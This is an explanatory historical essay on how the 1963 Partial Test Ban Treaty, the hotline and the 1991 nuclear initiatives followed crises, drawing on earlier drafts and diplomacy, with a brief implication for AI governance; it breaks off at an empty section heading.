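# Rapid arms control after crises: the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the hotline, the 1991 nuclear initiatives and what they imply for AI

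## What is a fast, crisis-driven arms control agreement?

In arms control, rival states limit their weapons, or how they test, deploy and use them, while remaining rivals. Most arms control agreements take years to negotiate, but a few measures followed within months of an event that had badly frightened the leaders who adopted them.

The hotline and the Partial Test Ban Treaty both followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and the two countries came close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to build the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow for emergencies. In August they and Britain signed the treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permits underground tests if no radioactive debris crosses the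 testing country's borders.

The other case began in August 1991, when hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and failed within three days. Within the next seven weeks, President George H. W. Bush and then Gorbachev announced large withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty. In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin repeated and somewhat extended the Soviet pledges on Russia's behalf. Together, these announcements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

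Any claim about how quickly governments reached an arms control agreement after a crisis needs a start date and an end date. Accounts of these episodes often say the deals took days or weeks. The last round of talks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty took only eleven days, but the treaty was signed more than nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and diplomats had been arguing about a test ban since 1955.

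### Why rivals agree to limits, and why it takes so long

The most widely used definition of arms control comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, writing in 1961. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, reprints it in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) alongside several that did not last. Schelling and Halperin started from the observation that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, making the arms competition less costly and risky, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. At about the same time, Robert Bowie defined arms control as "any agreement among several powers to regulate some aspect of their military capability".

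Two of the three fast cases are doubtful under Bowie's definition, because the hotline did not limit any weapons and the 1991 initiatives were matching announcements rather than an agreement. Schelling and Halperin's definition covers both, because each rested on a shared interest in preventing a war by accident or loss of control. Most specialists use this broader definition. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) counts the hotline as the first bilateral arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

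States also have more selfish aims in arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) sorts the aims into disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that policymakers have historically pursued several of them in the same negotiation. This mix can make agreement easier, because governments with different motives can sign the same text, but it also gives them plenty to haggle over. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* draws on Schelling to explain that both sides would gain from some deal but each wants the best one it can get, so a government that expects better terms later has a reason to wait.

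Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is the need to verify compliance. A state has little reason to keep a promise not to arm unless the other side would probably catch it cheating. But an inspector who enters a military base to confirm that one kind of weapon is absent also learns how the base is laid out and what else it holds, which would help the inspector's side in a war. When the access needed to catch cheating would leave the inspected state too exposed, no agreement suits both sides, even if both would be better off without the arms race.

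Coe and Vaynman give an example from the years between the world wars, when the great powers agreed limits on large warships but never on aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track its construction. A factory making civilian planes could switch quickly to military ones, and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how low its war stocks had fallen. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, especially opposition from officials and legislators who distrust any deal with an enemy. Coe and Vaynman reply that such people are hard to satisfy because governments will not accept monitoring intrusive enough to reassure them. The two explanations are compatible, and both apply to the test-ban talks.

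In arms control, verification means all the ways parties check one another's compliance. An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to look at a suspicious event or facility. National technical means are a state's own instruments for checking compliance without entering anyone else's territory, such as satellites, seismometers and aircraft that sample the air for radioactive particles.

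For a test ban, the choice between monitoring from outside and inspecting on site depended on where the bomb exploded. Other states had a good chance of detecting an explosion in the air or the sea from outside. An underground explosion could look like a small earthquake on a seismometer, and the United States wanted inspectors to settle the doubtful cases. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often maintained that three inspections a year were enough and that any more would amount to spying, but at other times his government would accept none. This disagreement repeatedly blocked a comprehensive test ban, which would have covered underground explosions as well. The two sides also disagreed about what to negotiate first. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Moscow held in the late 1950s that the parties should negotiate the treaty first and its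 verification afterwards.

### The parties and the Geneva committee

In the Cold War, the United States and its NATO allies opposed the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies. The states that mattered on nuclear testing in 1963 were the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow that year. France had tested its first bomb in February 1960 but did not join the negotiations.

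Much of the diplomacy before the final talks went through the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which opened in Geneva on 14 March 1962. Five members came from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact, and eight from neither alliance: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. France never took its seat, according to the membership list from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is why some accounts from the period refer to a seventeen-nation conference. One participant, in recollections published by ADST (2016), an American oral history archive for diplomats, describes the committee's declared goal as general and complete disarmament, with a total test ban as one part of it.

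Nobody came close to general disarmament, but the committee gave governments a place to present drafts, hear objections and return with new drafts, whatever the state of relations between Washington and Moscow. The American and Soviet delegates also signed the hotline agreement there. For the last round of test ban talks, the three nuclear powers left Geneva and met on their own in Moscow. The committee later grew and changed its name several times, and has been called the Conference on Disarmament since 1984.

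### Three measures of speed

Three intervals describe how fast a measure came about. Preparation time runs from the first serious proposal to the start of the final talks. Time since the shock runs from the crisis or accident to the signature or announcement. Negotiating time is the length of the final talks that produced the agreed text. The table lists these intervals and treats the Cuban crisis as ending on 28 October 1962, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

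| | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Hotline | 1991 initiatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Cuban Missile Crisis, to 28 October 1962 | Cuban Missile Crisis, to 28 October 1962 | Moscow coup, to 21 August 1991 |
| First serious proposal | May 1955 | 1958 as an idea; 18 April 1962 in a US draft treaty | No single date; some parts from the mid-1980s |
| Final talks | 15–25 July 1963 | 5 April–20 June 1963 | None |
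| Signature or announcement | 5 August 1963 | 20 June 1963 | 27 September 1991 (Bush), 5 October 1991 (Gorbachev) |
| Preparation time | About 8 years | About 5 years from the idea, 1 year from the draft | Roughly 5 years or more for some parts |
| Time since the shock | Just over 9 months | Just under 8 months | 5 weeks (Bush), 6 weeks (Gorbachev) |
| Negotiating time | 11 days | About 11 weeks | None |

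Preparation time is the least certain of these figures because it depends on what counts as the first serious proposal. For the test ban, the table uses May 1955, when five powers took up the subject in a United Nations subcommittee. The US National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* starts there too. The chronology that TIME printed in 1963 goes back to December 1946 and the first plans for international control of atomic energy. A stricter count could include only proposals for a ban that left out underground tests. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to negotiate a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, less than two years before the Moscow talks. All of these starting points fall before the missile crisis, as does the Anglo-American draft of August 1962, from which the negotiators in Moscow worked.

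The eleven days also exclude years of earlier negotiation. American, British and Soviet diplomats began test-ban talks in Geneva in October 1958 and had met 353 times by January 1962, when, according to TIME, the Soviet side walked out. The United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about inspections in February 1963, more than three months after the crisis, with the United States asking for seven a year and the Soviet Union offering two or three. The length of the process also depends on which end date is used. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the State Department's official record of American foreign policy, records that the three delegations initialled the text on 25 July and their governments signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October, almost a year after the crisis.

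The hotline agreement came sooner after the crisis than the test ban, but its final talks took longer. The official American narrative attached to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which set up the hotline, traces the idea to worries in the 1950s about surprise attack and accidental war. At Geneva in 1962, the United States in April and the Soviet Union in July had each proposed better communications between leaders as part of a much larger disarmament plan. After the crisis, on 12 December, the United States proposed the link again, this time as a measure the parties could adopt separately. Miller dates the Soviet acceptance to 5 April 1963. Counted from the December proposal, the final talks would have lasted six months, but the United States spent most of that time waiting for an answer.

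The 1991 initiatives fit the scheme least well because they involved no joint text to negotiate. Each president announced steps his own side would take and invited the other to match them. They also came soonest after the shock of the three, with Bush acting in about five weeks. The drawback, as NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, points out, was that the pledges were not legally binding and came with no means of verification. Like the other two, the initiatives drew on earlier ideas. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* noted that American experts had discussed many of the elements for years. NATO had already called for talks on removing short-range nuclear weapons from Europe, and Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had argued since the mid-1980s for a ban on nuclear cruise missiles aboard ships. The National Security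 Archive (2016), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, adds that some of what Bush announced took up proposals Gorbachev had made years before.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Most of the terms political scientists use to describe how an old proposal suddenly succeeds come from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon asked why governments take up some problems and ignore others that look just as serious. He described three streams that run through politics more or less independently. The problem stream contains conditions that people have come to think a government should do something about. The policy stream contains proposals that officials and experts work on whether or not anyone in power is interested. The political stream contains elections, changes of leader, pressure from organised groups and the public mood.

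In Kingdon's account, a proposal gets onto the agenda when the three streams meet. He called the short period in which they can be joined a policy window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that someone usually has to join them. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They put time and energy into persuading others that the solution they favour answers the problem of the day. A focusing event is a sudden, visible occurrence, such as a disaster or a war scare, that pushes a problem up the agenda. In these terms, the missile crisis was a focusing event and the papers lying in Geneva belonged to the policy stream.

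*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews four decades of work on Kingdon's idea of a policy window and reports Thomas Birkland's finding that a focusing event's effect depends on the circumstances in which it happens. The event is more likely to open a window if the public already cares about the subject, the causes and the harm are clear, and organised groups are ready to press their case. Later researchers split the window in two. During the first, a problem and a proposal come together and the matter gets onto the agenda. During the second, politicians bargain over whether to adopt the proposal, and anyone with a veto can stop it. The months after the missile crisis look much like this. Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other about arms control as the crisis ended, then spent the winter and spring stuck on inspections.

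The framework needs to be applied to arms control with care. Kingdon built it to explain how a single government sets its agenda, and DeLeo and colleagues find that the largest group of recent studies using it concerns health policy. An arms control agreement needs favourable politics in at least two capitals at once, and two governments may draw opposite lessons from the same scare. The framework's terms are also loose, and Signé records the long-standing complaint that it may describe events better than it predicts them. Anyone who studies only successful agreements will always seem to find a window. Testing the framework requires checking whether the same conditions were missing when a scare led to no agreement, and the Cold War offers several near misses, events that could have led to nuclear war but did not, for this purpose.

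In all three cases, the proposals or their main parts predated the shock. The shock may have led leaders to accept a smaller deal than the one they had been holding out for, or given them political cover against opponents at home. It may only have affected the timing of something that would have happened anyway. If shocks mainly speed up the adoption of work that diplomats have already done, a frightening event involving AI would quickly produce only what governments had prepared beforehand.

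## How much of the test ban was written before the crisis?

On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the missile crisis began, the United States and Britain submitted two draft treaties to the disarmament committee in Geneva. One was a comprehensive test ban with international inspection. The other, *Draft treaty* (1962), was a four-page partial ban that left out underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both. When it accepted a partial ban in the summer of 1963, the negotiators in Moscow kept several of the 1962 draft's rules almost word for word. They took the withdrawal clause and most of the preamble from Soviet texts that the West first saw that July.

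### Fallout, experts and a moratorium

Demand for a test ban grew out of fear of fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. On 28 February 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Bravo, in the Pacific. It yielded fifteen megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Burr and Montford (2003) write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that radiation certainly played a part in the death of one crew member. They count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that testing harmed anyone's health, though its own studies had raised doubts about radioactive strontium in food.

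President Eisenhower was drawn early to a testing moratorium, partly because he worried about how the United States looked. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. But Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower was reluctant to oppose them.

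At the United Nations, meanwhile, governments were already proposing ways to stop testing, though they differed on whether to agree on verification first. The Committee on Disarmament's *Tabulation of Proposals Concerning Nuclear Disarmament* (1982) lists several proposals from 1957 alone. In January the United States offered to limit tests, and eventually ban them, once production of nuclear material for weapons had stopped. Two days later the Soviet Union called on all testing states to stop at once. In September Japan suggested that those states suspend tests as soon as they agreed in principle on verification, and in November India proposed that a commission of experts supervise a suspension.

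The Soviet Union added to the pressure for a ban in March 1958 by announcing that it was halting its own tests. Eisenhower and Macmillan then agreed with Khrushchev to sponsor a conference of scientific experts on how to monitor a ban. The conference met in Geneva that summer and compared four ways to detect explosions: sampling the air, listening for sound waves, recording tremors and picking up electromagnetic signals. The experts concluded that 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how an international body would decide that a suspicious tremor called for an inspection.

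Their report was still encouraging enough that the next day, 22 August, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did the same. All three hurried through a last round of tests in September and October, and on 31 October they opened talks in Geneva that ran to more than 350 meetings.

The talks came closest to success in the spring of 1960. By then the negotiators had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which a moratorium would cover. The leaders still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium, possibly at their Paris summit in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the resulting crisis ended the chance of a deal in Paris.

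Diplomats kept meeting and drafting, and at their 292nd meeting, on 18 April 1961, the United States and Britain submitted a full draft treaty, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 3 June 1961 from the Permanent Representatives* (1961). But on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union broke the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following spring. The United States and the Soviet Union together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

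The Soviet return to testing in September 1961 shaped the Western drafts of 1962. American officials believed that Moscow had used the pause to prepare for new tests. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* records a November 1961 discussion in which the CIA's Herbert Scoville said that Soviet weapon designers had worked vigorously since 1958 and that preparations for the new series had probably begun in the spring. When the Geneva talks reopened that month, the American delegate, Arthur Dean, ruled out any promise not to test before there was a treaty, in a statement quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The near-agreement of 1960 had relied on a moratorium for the tests hardest to detect. After September 1961 the United States would accept only a treaty with inspections or, failing that, one that still allowed underground tests.

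### The two drafts of August 1962

By the summer of 1962, a three-power subcommittee of the Geneva committee had two rival plans for a comprehensive ban and a compromise from the eight non-aligned members. Washington and London began to consider a more limited ban. State Department document lists show that Kennedy's senior advisers discussed an atmospheric treaty alongside a comprehensive one on 26 July. The department's *August 1962* records that Macmillan sent Kennedy his views on both treaties on 1 August.

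The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962) records Dean's explanation of the results to the subcommittee on 28 August. The comprehensive draft, ENDC/58, revised the one from April 1961. It would have set up a scientific commission of fifteen members: four from the Western side, four from the Soviet bloc and seven nominated jointly by the three nuclear powers. The commission would oversee a network of detection stations and certify any tremor it could not explain. The other side could then ask for an inspection, up to a yearly quota. To calm fears of spying, Dean was willing to have the inspectors travel in Soviet planes with Soviet pilots, along routes the Soviet government chose.

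The partial draft, ENDC/59, needed none of this machinery. Dean's government preferred the comprehensive draft, but he said the partial one was still worth having because it would slow the development of weapons, stop further fallout and discourage other countries from building a bomb, since no nuclear power had conducted its first test underground. He also predicted that it would not take long to negotiate.

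Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet delegate, had already rejected the comprehensive draft on the day it appeared and attacked the partial one as an attempt to legalise underground testing, according to The Press' *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals* (1962). Joseph Godber, for Britain, replied that banning the other three kinds of test would leave the legal position of underground tests unchanged. Kuznetsov maintained that national instruments could already detect every nuclear explosion, so the West had no technical reason to exclude any of them from a ban.

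### The partial draft and the final treaty

When the Moscow talks opened on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev handed over a short Soviet draft. Averell Harriman, leading the American delegation, gave him the August 1962 text in return and said it was longer and covered some further points, as he reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The table compares the 1962 draft with the treaty the talks produced. The "original parties" are the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

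| | Partial draft, August 1962 | Final treaty, August 1963 | Main origin of the final wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Bans tests in three environments, and underground tests that spread debris abroad | Keeps these limits and extends them to every nuclear explosion | 1962 draft, with changes by both sides |
| Peaceful explosions | Permits them if all three original parties consent | Makes no exception for them | New in July 1963 |
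| Withdrawal | Three grounds, all involving a nuclear test; a party must first request a conference | "Extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject; three months' notice | Soviet texts of July 1963 |
| Amendment | Needs all original parties and two-thirds of the others | Needs all original parties and a majority of all parties | 1962 draft, with a lower threshold |
| Accession and entry into force | Takes effect after ratification; others may join | The same, with three governments holding the papers | 1962 draft, with new depositaries |

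The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, accepted much of the Western draft at the first working session, on 16 July. According to Harriman's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, the accepted parts included the rule on underground debris, the ban on helping other states to test, the three-power veto over amendments and the provision on ratification. Gromyko wanted to remove the articles on peaceful explosions and withdrawal.

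The debris rule is the clearest example of treaty language that predates the crisis. The final text, in the UK government's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964), bans underground explosions that cause debris "to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state responsible. Dean had used nearly the same words in Geneva in August 1962. His account of the comprehensive draft also includes a commitment to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" tests elsewhere. That commitment became the second paragraph of Article I.

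Other parts of Article I changed in Moscow. The Western side accepted a Soviet definition of the three environments after Gromyko objected that the American wording might not cover explosions in lakes and other inland waters. The negotiators also added a sentence saying that the debris rule would not hinder a later ban on all tests. The Soviets proposed the idea, and the Americans and British wrote the version that both sides accepted on 22 July, according to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*.

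The treaty was stricter on peaceful explosions than either side's draft. Engineers in both countries hoped to use nuclear explosives for large earthworks such as canals, and the 1962 draft would have allowed this if all three powers consented. The Soviet draft banned only weapons tests, which implied that other explosions were allowed, as the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, pointed out. When the Americans gave up the article on peaceful uses, they wanted Article I to cover peaceful explosions instead. Harriman and Fisher reported in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18* that by 17 July the drafting committee had new wording, which banned weapons tests and, in the final treaty's phrase, "any other nuclear explosion". George Ball, then acting secretary of state, later told Kennedy that without extra controls nobody could easily tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, as quoted in *Limited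 Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

Little of the 1962 draft's withdrawal article survives in the final treaty. The draft let a party leave if another party broke the treaty, or if a test by an outsider or one it could not trace endangered its security. The party first had to request a conference and, if one met, explain its reasons there. The Soviet draft of July 1963 had no withdrawal clause. Gromyko thought discussing withdrawal would weaken the treaty in the eyes of the public, although his government had France's tests in mind just as the Americans had China's future ones. The negotiators based the final clause on Soviet wording about extraordinary circumstances, which they narrowed to events related to the treaty's subject. The notice period, which the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* gives as ninety days, also came from the Soviet text. A government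 can leave more freely today than under the 1962 draft, because it alone decides whether such an event has happened.

The amendment rule kept each original party's veto but replaced the two-thirds requirement with a simple majority. The Americans asked for this change so that they could more easily bring peaceful explosions back later. The main novelty in the rules for joining the treaty was that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would all act as depositaries, the governments that hold the official papers. This made it easier to admit states that one of the three did not recognise, since they could deal with another.

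The preamble, in which the parties name general and complete disarmament as their principal aim and promise to keep seeking an end to all tests, is largely Soviet. The American delegation assembled a text from parts of the Soviet draft and offered it on 19 July, as Harriman and Fisher explain in *Telegram 224 from Moscow, July 19*. The final treaty reproduces that text almost unchanged.

Each side also lost something from its draft. The Western text of 1962 provided for a cut-off date for testing, an idea Dean credited to the Mexican delegate, Luis Padilla Nervo. The treaty has no such date and took effect on ratification. The Soviet draft referred to France, and Khrushchev agreed on the first day to drop the reference.

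### What a ready text could and could not settle

The existing draft spared the negotiators some difficult work on definitions. An underground explosion can crack the surface and leak radioactive material, and Gromyko described such a case as half underground and half atmospheric. A treaty that banned tests in the air and permitted them below ground needed a rule for such cases. Western lawyers had written one by August 1962, and Gromyko accepted it in a single sitting. The draft also required ratification before the treaty took effect, which suited the American Senate.

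The Western governments had also finished much of their internal bargaining. Harriman told Hailsham, in front of Gromyko, that officials in Washington had studied the articles at length and that each phrase had a definite meaning, according to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. Harriman could therefore agree quickly to anything close to the prepared text. But he resisted the Soviet addition to the debris rule, largely because Washington had not examined it, even though Hailsham saw no objection in principle.

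Even with a draft written, not everyone in Washington supported a ban. Burr and Montford report that in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, still argued that the country needed to test in all environments to achieve or maintain superiority. Kennedy had a text he was prepared to sign, but he would need the Chiefs' support to get it through the Senate.

If the two sides had settled the bargain but had no draft, their lawyers would probably have needed some extra weeks, rather than years, to write the treaty. Gromyko said from the start that the language would be easy once the sides agreed on substance, and his delegation produced a complete composite treaty on 19 July, the fifth day of the talks, according to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*. Part of that text came from the Western draft, so it does not show that the negotiators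 could have started from nothing. The earlier years of talks helped more than the ready wording did, because they showed which terms each government would refuse, and the draft for a partial ban avoided the dispute over inspections.

The United States had drafted two test ban treaties before the crisis, but the Soviet Union did not yet want a limited ban. In August 1962, Dean told Kuznetsov that the United States was ready to sign either draft as soon as they could negotiate it. Burr and Montford find that Khrushchev refused to consider a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. On 15 July, Khrushchev told Harriman that he would not accept even one inspection, then offered to sign a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which required no inspections. Kuznetsov had turned down essentially the same bargain less than eleven months earlier.

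## Did the Cuban Missile Crisis cause the test ban?

Kennedy and Khrushchev's letters only partly support the usual explanation that the missile crisis changed Khrushchev's mind. The JFK Library's *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a lesson plan for American schools, places a turning point just after the crisis, when the two leaders had faced the possibility of nuclear war and began to talk more seriously. But the letters show that they were already close to a partial ban before Kennedy knew about the missiles, and the Soviet offer that led to the treaty came eight months after the crisis ended.

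### The letters before the crisis

On 28 September 1962 Khrushchev made two offers on testing in a private letter, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). He preferred a ban on all tests, and would accept two or three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil to ease American doubts about underground explosions. British scientists had suggested such stations that month at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings between scientists from East and West. If the West was not ready for a full ban, he would sign one covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, provided that the nuclear powers also stopped testing underground for five years while they negotiated. Without that pause, he wrote, the United States would go on improving its weapons underground and the Soviet Union would have to keep testing in the atmosphere.

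Kennedy answered on 8 October in a *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. He objected to the five-year pause because he did not want to ask the Senate for a treaty that the parties would discard if the underground talks failed. He still thought the two countries were "within striking distance" of a three-environment ban and wanted to finish it by 1 January 1963. Eight days later his advisers showed him photographs of missile sites in Cuba.

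These letters qualify Burr and Montford's finding that Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. The ban he rejected would have left the United States free to test underground. In October 1962 the main obstacle to a partial ban was his demand for a pause in underground testing, which he dropped in July 1963. Anyone who credits the Cuban crisis with the treaty has to explain why he dropped the demand and why he waited eight months.

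### A concession, then a deadlock

Khrushchev brought up the test ban at the height of the crisis. His *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962* is best known for offering to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its own from Turkey. He added that a settlement could make a test ban easier to reach, and that the two governments' positions on testing were "very close together". The next day, he agreed to withdraw the missiles and asked to keep discussing nuclear weapons and disarmament. According to the State Department, Kennedy replied within hours that they should give priority to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban.

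On 19 December Khrushchev made a real concession. After about a year of refusing any inspections, he offered two or three a year, writing that with the Cuban crisis over, the two countries could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. But the offer applied to a comprehensive ban, which was much harder to agree on than a partial one. The two sides put the goodwill that followed the crisis into that treaty rather than the partial ban. In his reply of 28 December, published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy welcomed the principle but disputed the number, and talks in New York in January did not resolve the disagreement.

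Most of the goodwill had gone by spring. On 5 April 1963 Kennedy met his closest advisers to discuss a long, hostile message that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had shown to the president's brother Robert. The National Security Archive's *April 5, 1963 Conversation between Secretary of State Dean Rusk* (1963) gives a partial transcript. Robert Kennedy thought the message sounded like a man who had been knocked down and wanted to prove he was still tough. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow and the group's expert on Khrushchev, saw signs that the Soviet leaders were considering a much harder line. He thought attacks on Soviet ships by Cuban exiles had provoked the message, and that Khrushchev mainly worried that the United States would overthrow Fidel Castro. Several people at the meeting feared that the Soviets would shoot down an American reconnaissance plane over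 Cuba.

Five months after the crisis, Cuba was still causing friction and had begun to threaten a second confrontation. This also gave Kennedy a reason to repair contact with Khrushchev, and he and his advisers decided to revive the two leaders' private correspondence and send someone senior to Moscow. Kennedy proposed the visit in a second *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, which Thompson delivered to Dobrynin on 11 April. In it he blamed the dispute over inspection numbers on an "honest misunderstanding", promised to act against the exiles' raids, and said that reconnaissance flights over Cuba would continue.

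### From the joint letter to East Berlin

The mission that negotiated the treaty grew out of a separate letter, which Macmillan had pressed for. He and Kennedy sent it to Khrushchev on 15 April, and the State Department has since published it. They admitted that the negotiators were deadlocked over inspections because neither side wanted to give up more without a finished treaty in return. They offered to send "very senior representatives" to Moscow who could speak for them directly to Khrushchev, and to hold a summit if the envoys came close to agreement.

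The ambassadors delivered the letter on 24 April, and Khrushchev replied about testing on 8 May. Kennedy was not hopeful. According to The Press' *Almost A Nuclear Summit* (1963), he agreed that month with forecasts that failure in Geneva would bring another round of tests, and said the genie might then be out of the bottle for good. The newspaper called Khrushchev's later acceptance of talks in Moscow surprising. Macmillan told the House of Commons on 18 June that the talks had come out of the three leaders' correspondence (Hansard, 1963).

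Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to the Soviet Union and the Cold War, and argued that both alliances had a deep interest in a just peace and in halting the arms race. He promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. The State Department notes that Khrushchev later told Harriman it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. He said this on 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, so the compliment is poor evidence of what he thought in June. The speech did not bring about the Moscow meeting, since Khrushchev had already agreed to it, but it may well have influenced what he offered there.

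The speech set a comprehensive ban as the aim of the talks, but few officials in Washington expected to get one. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* contains a Pentagon account, written that August, of a meeting of senior officials on 13 June. They had four possible subjects for the Moscow talks: a comprehensive ban, a partial ban, a non-proliferation agreement, and a non-aggression pact between the two alliances. The Defense Department preferred the non-proliferation agreement, which at least one of its officials saw as a way to steer the government away from a comprehensive ban. Harriman, whom Kennedy had just chosen to lead the mission, was not optimistic. He said that if Washington expected a refusal, it should either cancel the trip or treat it as propaganda.

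Thompson brought up the partial ban. He and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had apparently already put it to Dobrynin, arguing that the United States was ahead in small battlefield weapons, that the Soviet Union could catch up under an atmospheric treaty, and that such a treaty would also help stop other countries from getting the bomb. The argument was designed to appeal to Moscow. Others at the meeting doubted that a partial ban would do much to achieve its main purpose, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

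At about the same time, Khrushchev hinted to Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, that he might accept a partial ban, and Spaak told Washington and NATO. But American officials also received contrary signals. A telegram of 14 June, quoted by the State Department, mentions "disturbing indications" that a new Soviet test series was about to begin.

Khrushchev settled the matter on 2 July, when he said in a speech in East Berlin that his government was willing to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, since the Western powers were obstructing a ban on all tests. He did not ask for a pause in underground testing. He also claimed that he had made this proposal before and that Western demands for inspection had blocked it. That was untrue of 1962, when the Western draft of August required no inspections and Khrushchev himself added the extra condition in the September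 letters. He vaguely linked the new offer to a non-aggression pact. According to the Pentagon account, American officials began to take the partial ban much more seriously only after this speech.

The account is persuasive on this point because its author wrote it after the treaty had succeeded, when officials had every reason to remember expecting that success. The three governments signed the treaty 34 days after the speech, and almost all of the rapid progress that people remember happened in those five weeks.

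### How far Cuba explains it

Fear of nuclear war is the simplest link between the crisis and the treaty, but it is indirect, because ending atmospheric tests would not have made another confrontation like Cuba less likely or easier to control. Fear could have made both leaders want some agreement, and they had done the most work on testing. Kennedy and Macmillan reasoned similarly in April, when they told Khrushchev that agreement on tests now seemed possible and that any agreement would build confidence for others.

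Historians who consider the crisis decisive tend to rely more on Khrushchev's political position. Since 1958 he had tried to win concessions over Berlin with threats and exaggerated claims of Soviet nuclear strength, and that approach had failed publicly in Cuba. His biographer William Taubman argues that Khrushchev then had to prove to critics at home that retreating had improved relations with Washington. Matthew Evangelista also thinks Khrushchev wanted a success in disarmament to offset the Cuban failure. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali regard the crisis as necessary for the treaty but not sufficient, because Kennedy had to make concessions too.

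Mastny (2008), in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that the crisis left Khrushchev too weak to compromise, because Chinese leaders and hardliners in Moscow could accuse him of first provoking the United States and then giving in. In Mastny's account, Khrushchev had more room to negotiate only after his colleague Anastas Mikoyan had repaired relations with Castro. The angry message of April 1963 supports the claim that Khrushchev was under attack, but his offer of inspections in December 1962, less than two months after he had backed down, is harder to reconcile with Mastny's argument.

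The letters support only part of the case that the Cuban Missile Crisis caused the test ban. The crisis made the ban a higher priority for both Kennedy and Khrushchev and very probably prompted the December offer. It also left disputes that led Kennedy to reopen their private correspondence. But the two leaders had set up that private channel and nearly agreed on a partial ban before the crisis, and the letters contain no sign that it led Khrushchev to drop his demand for a pause in underground tests.

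### China, Germany, fallout and the tests already done

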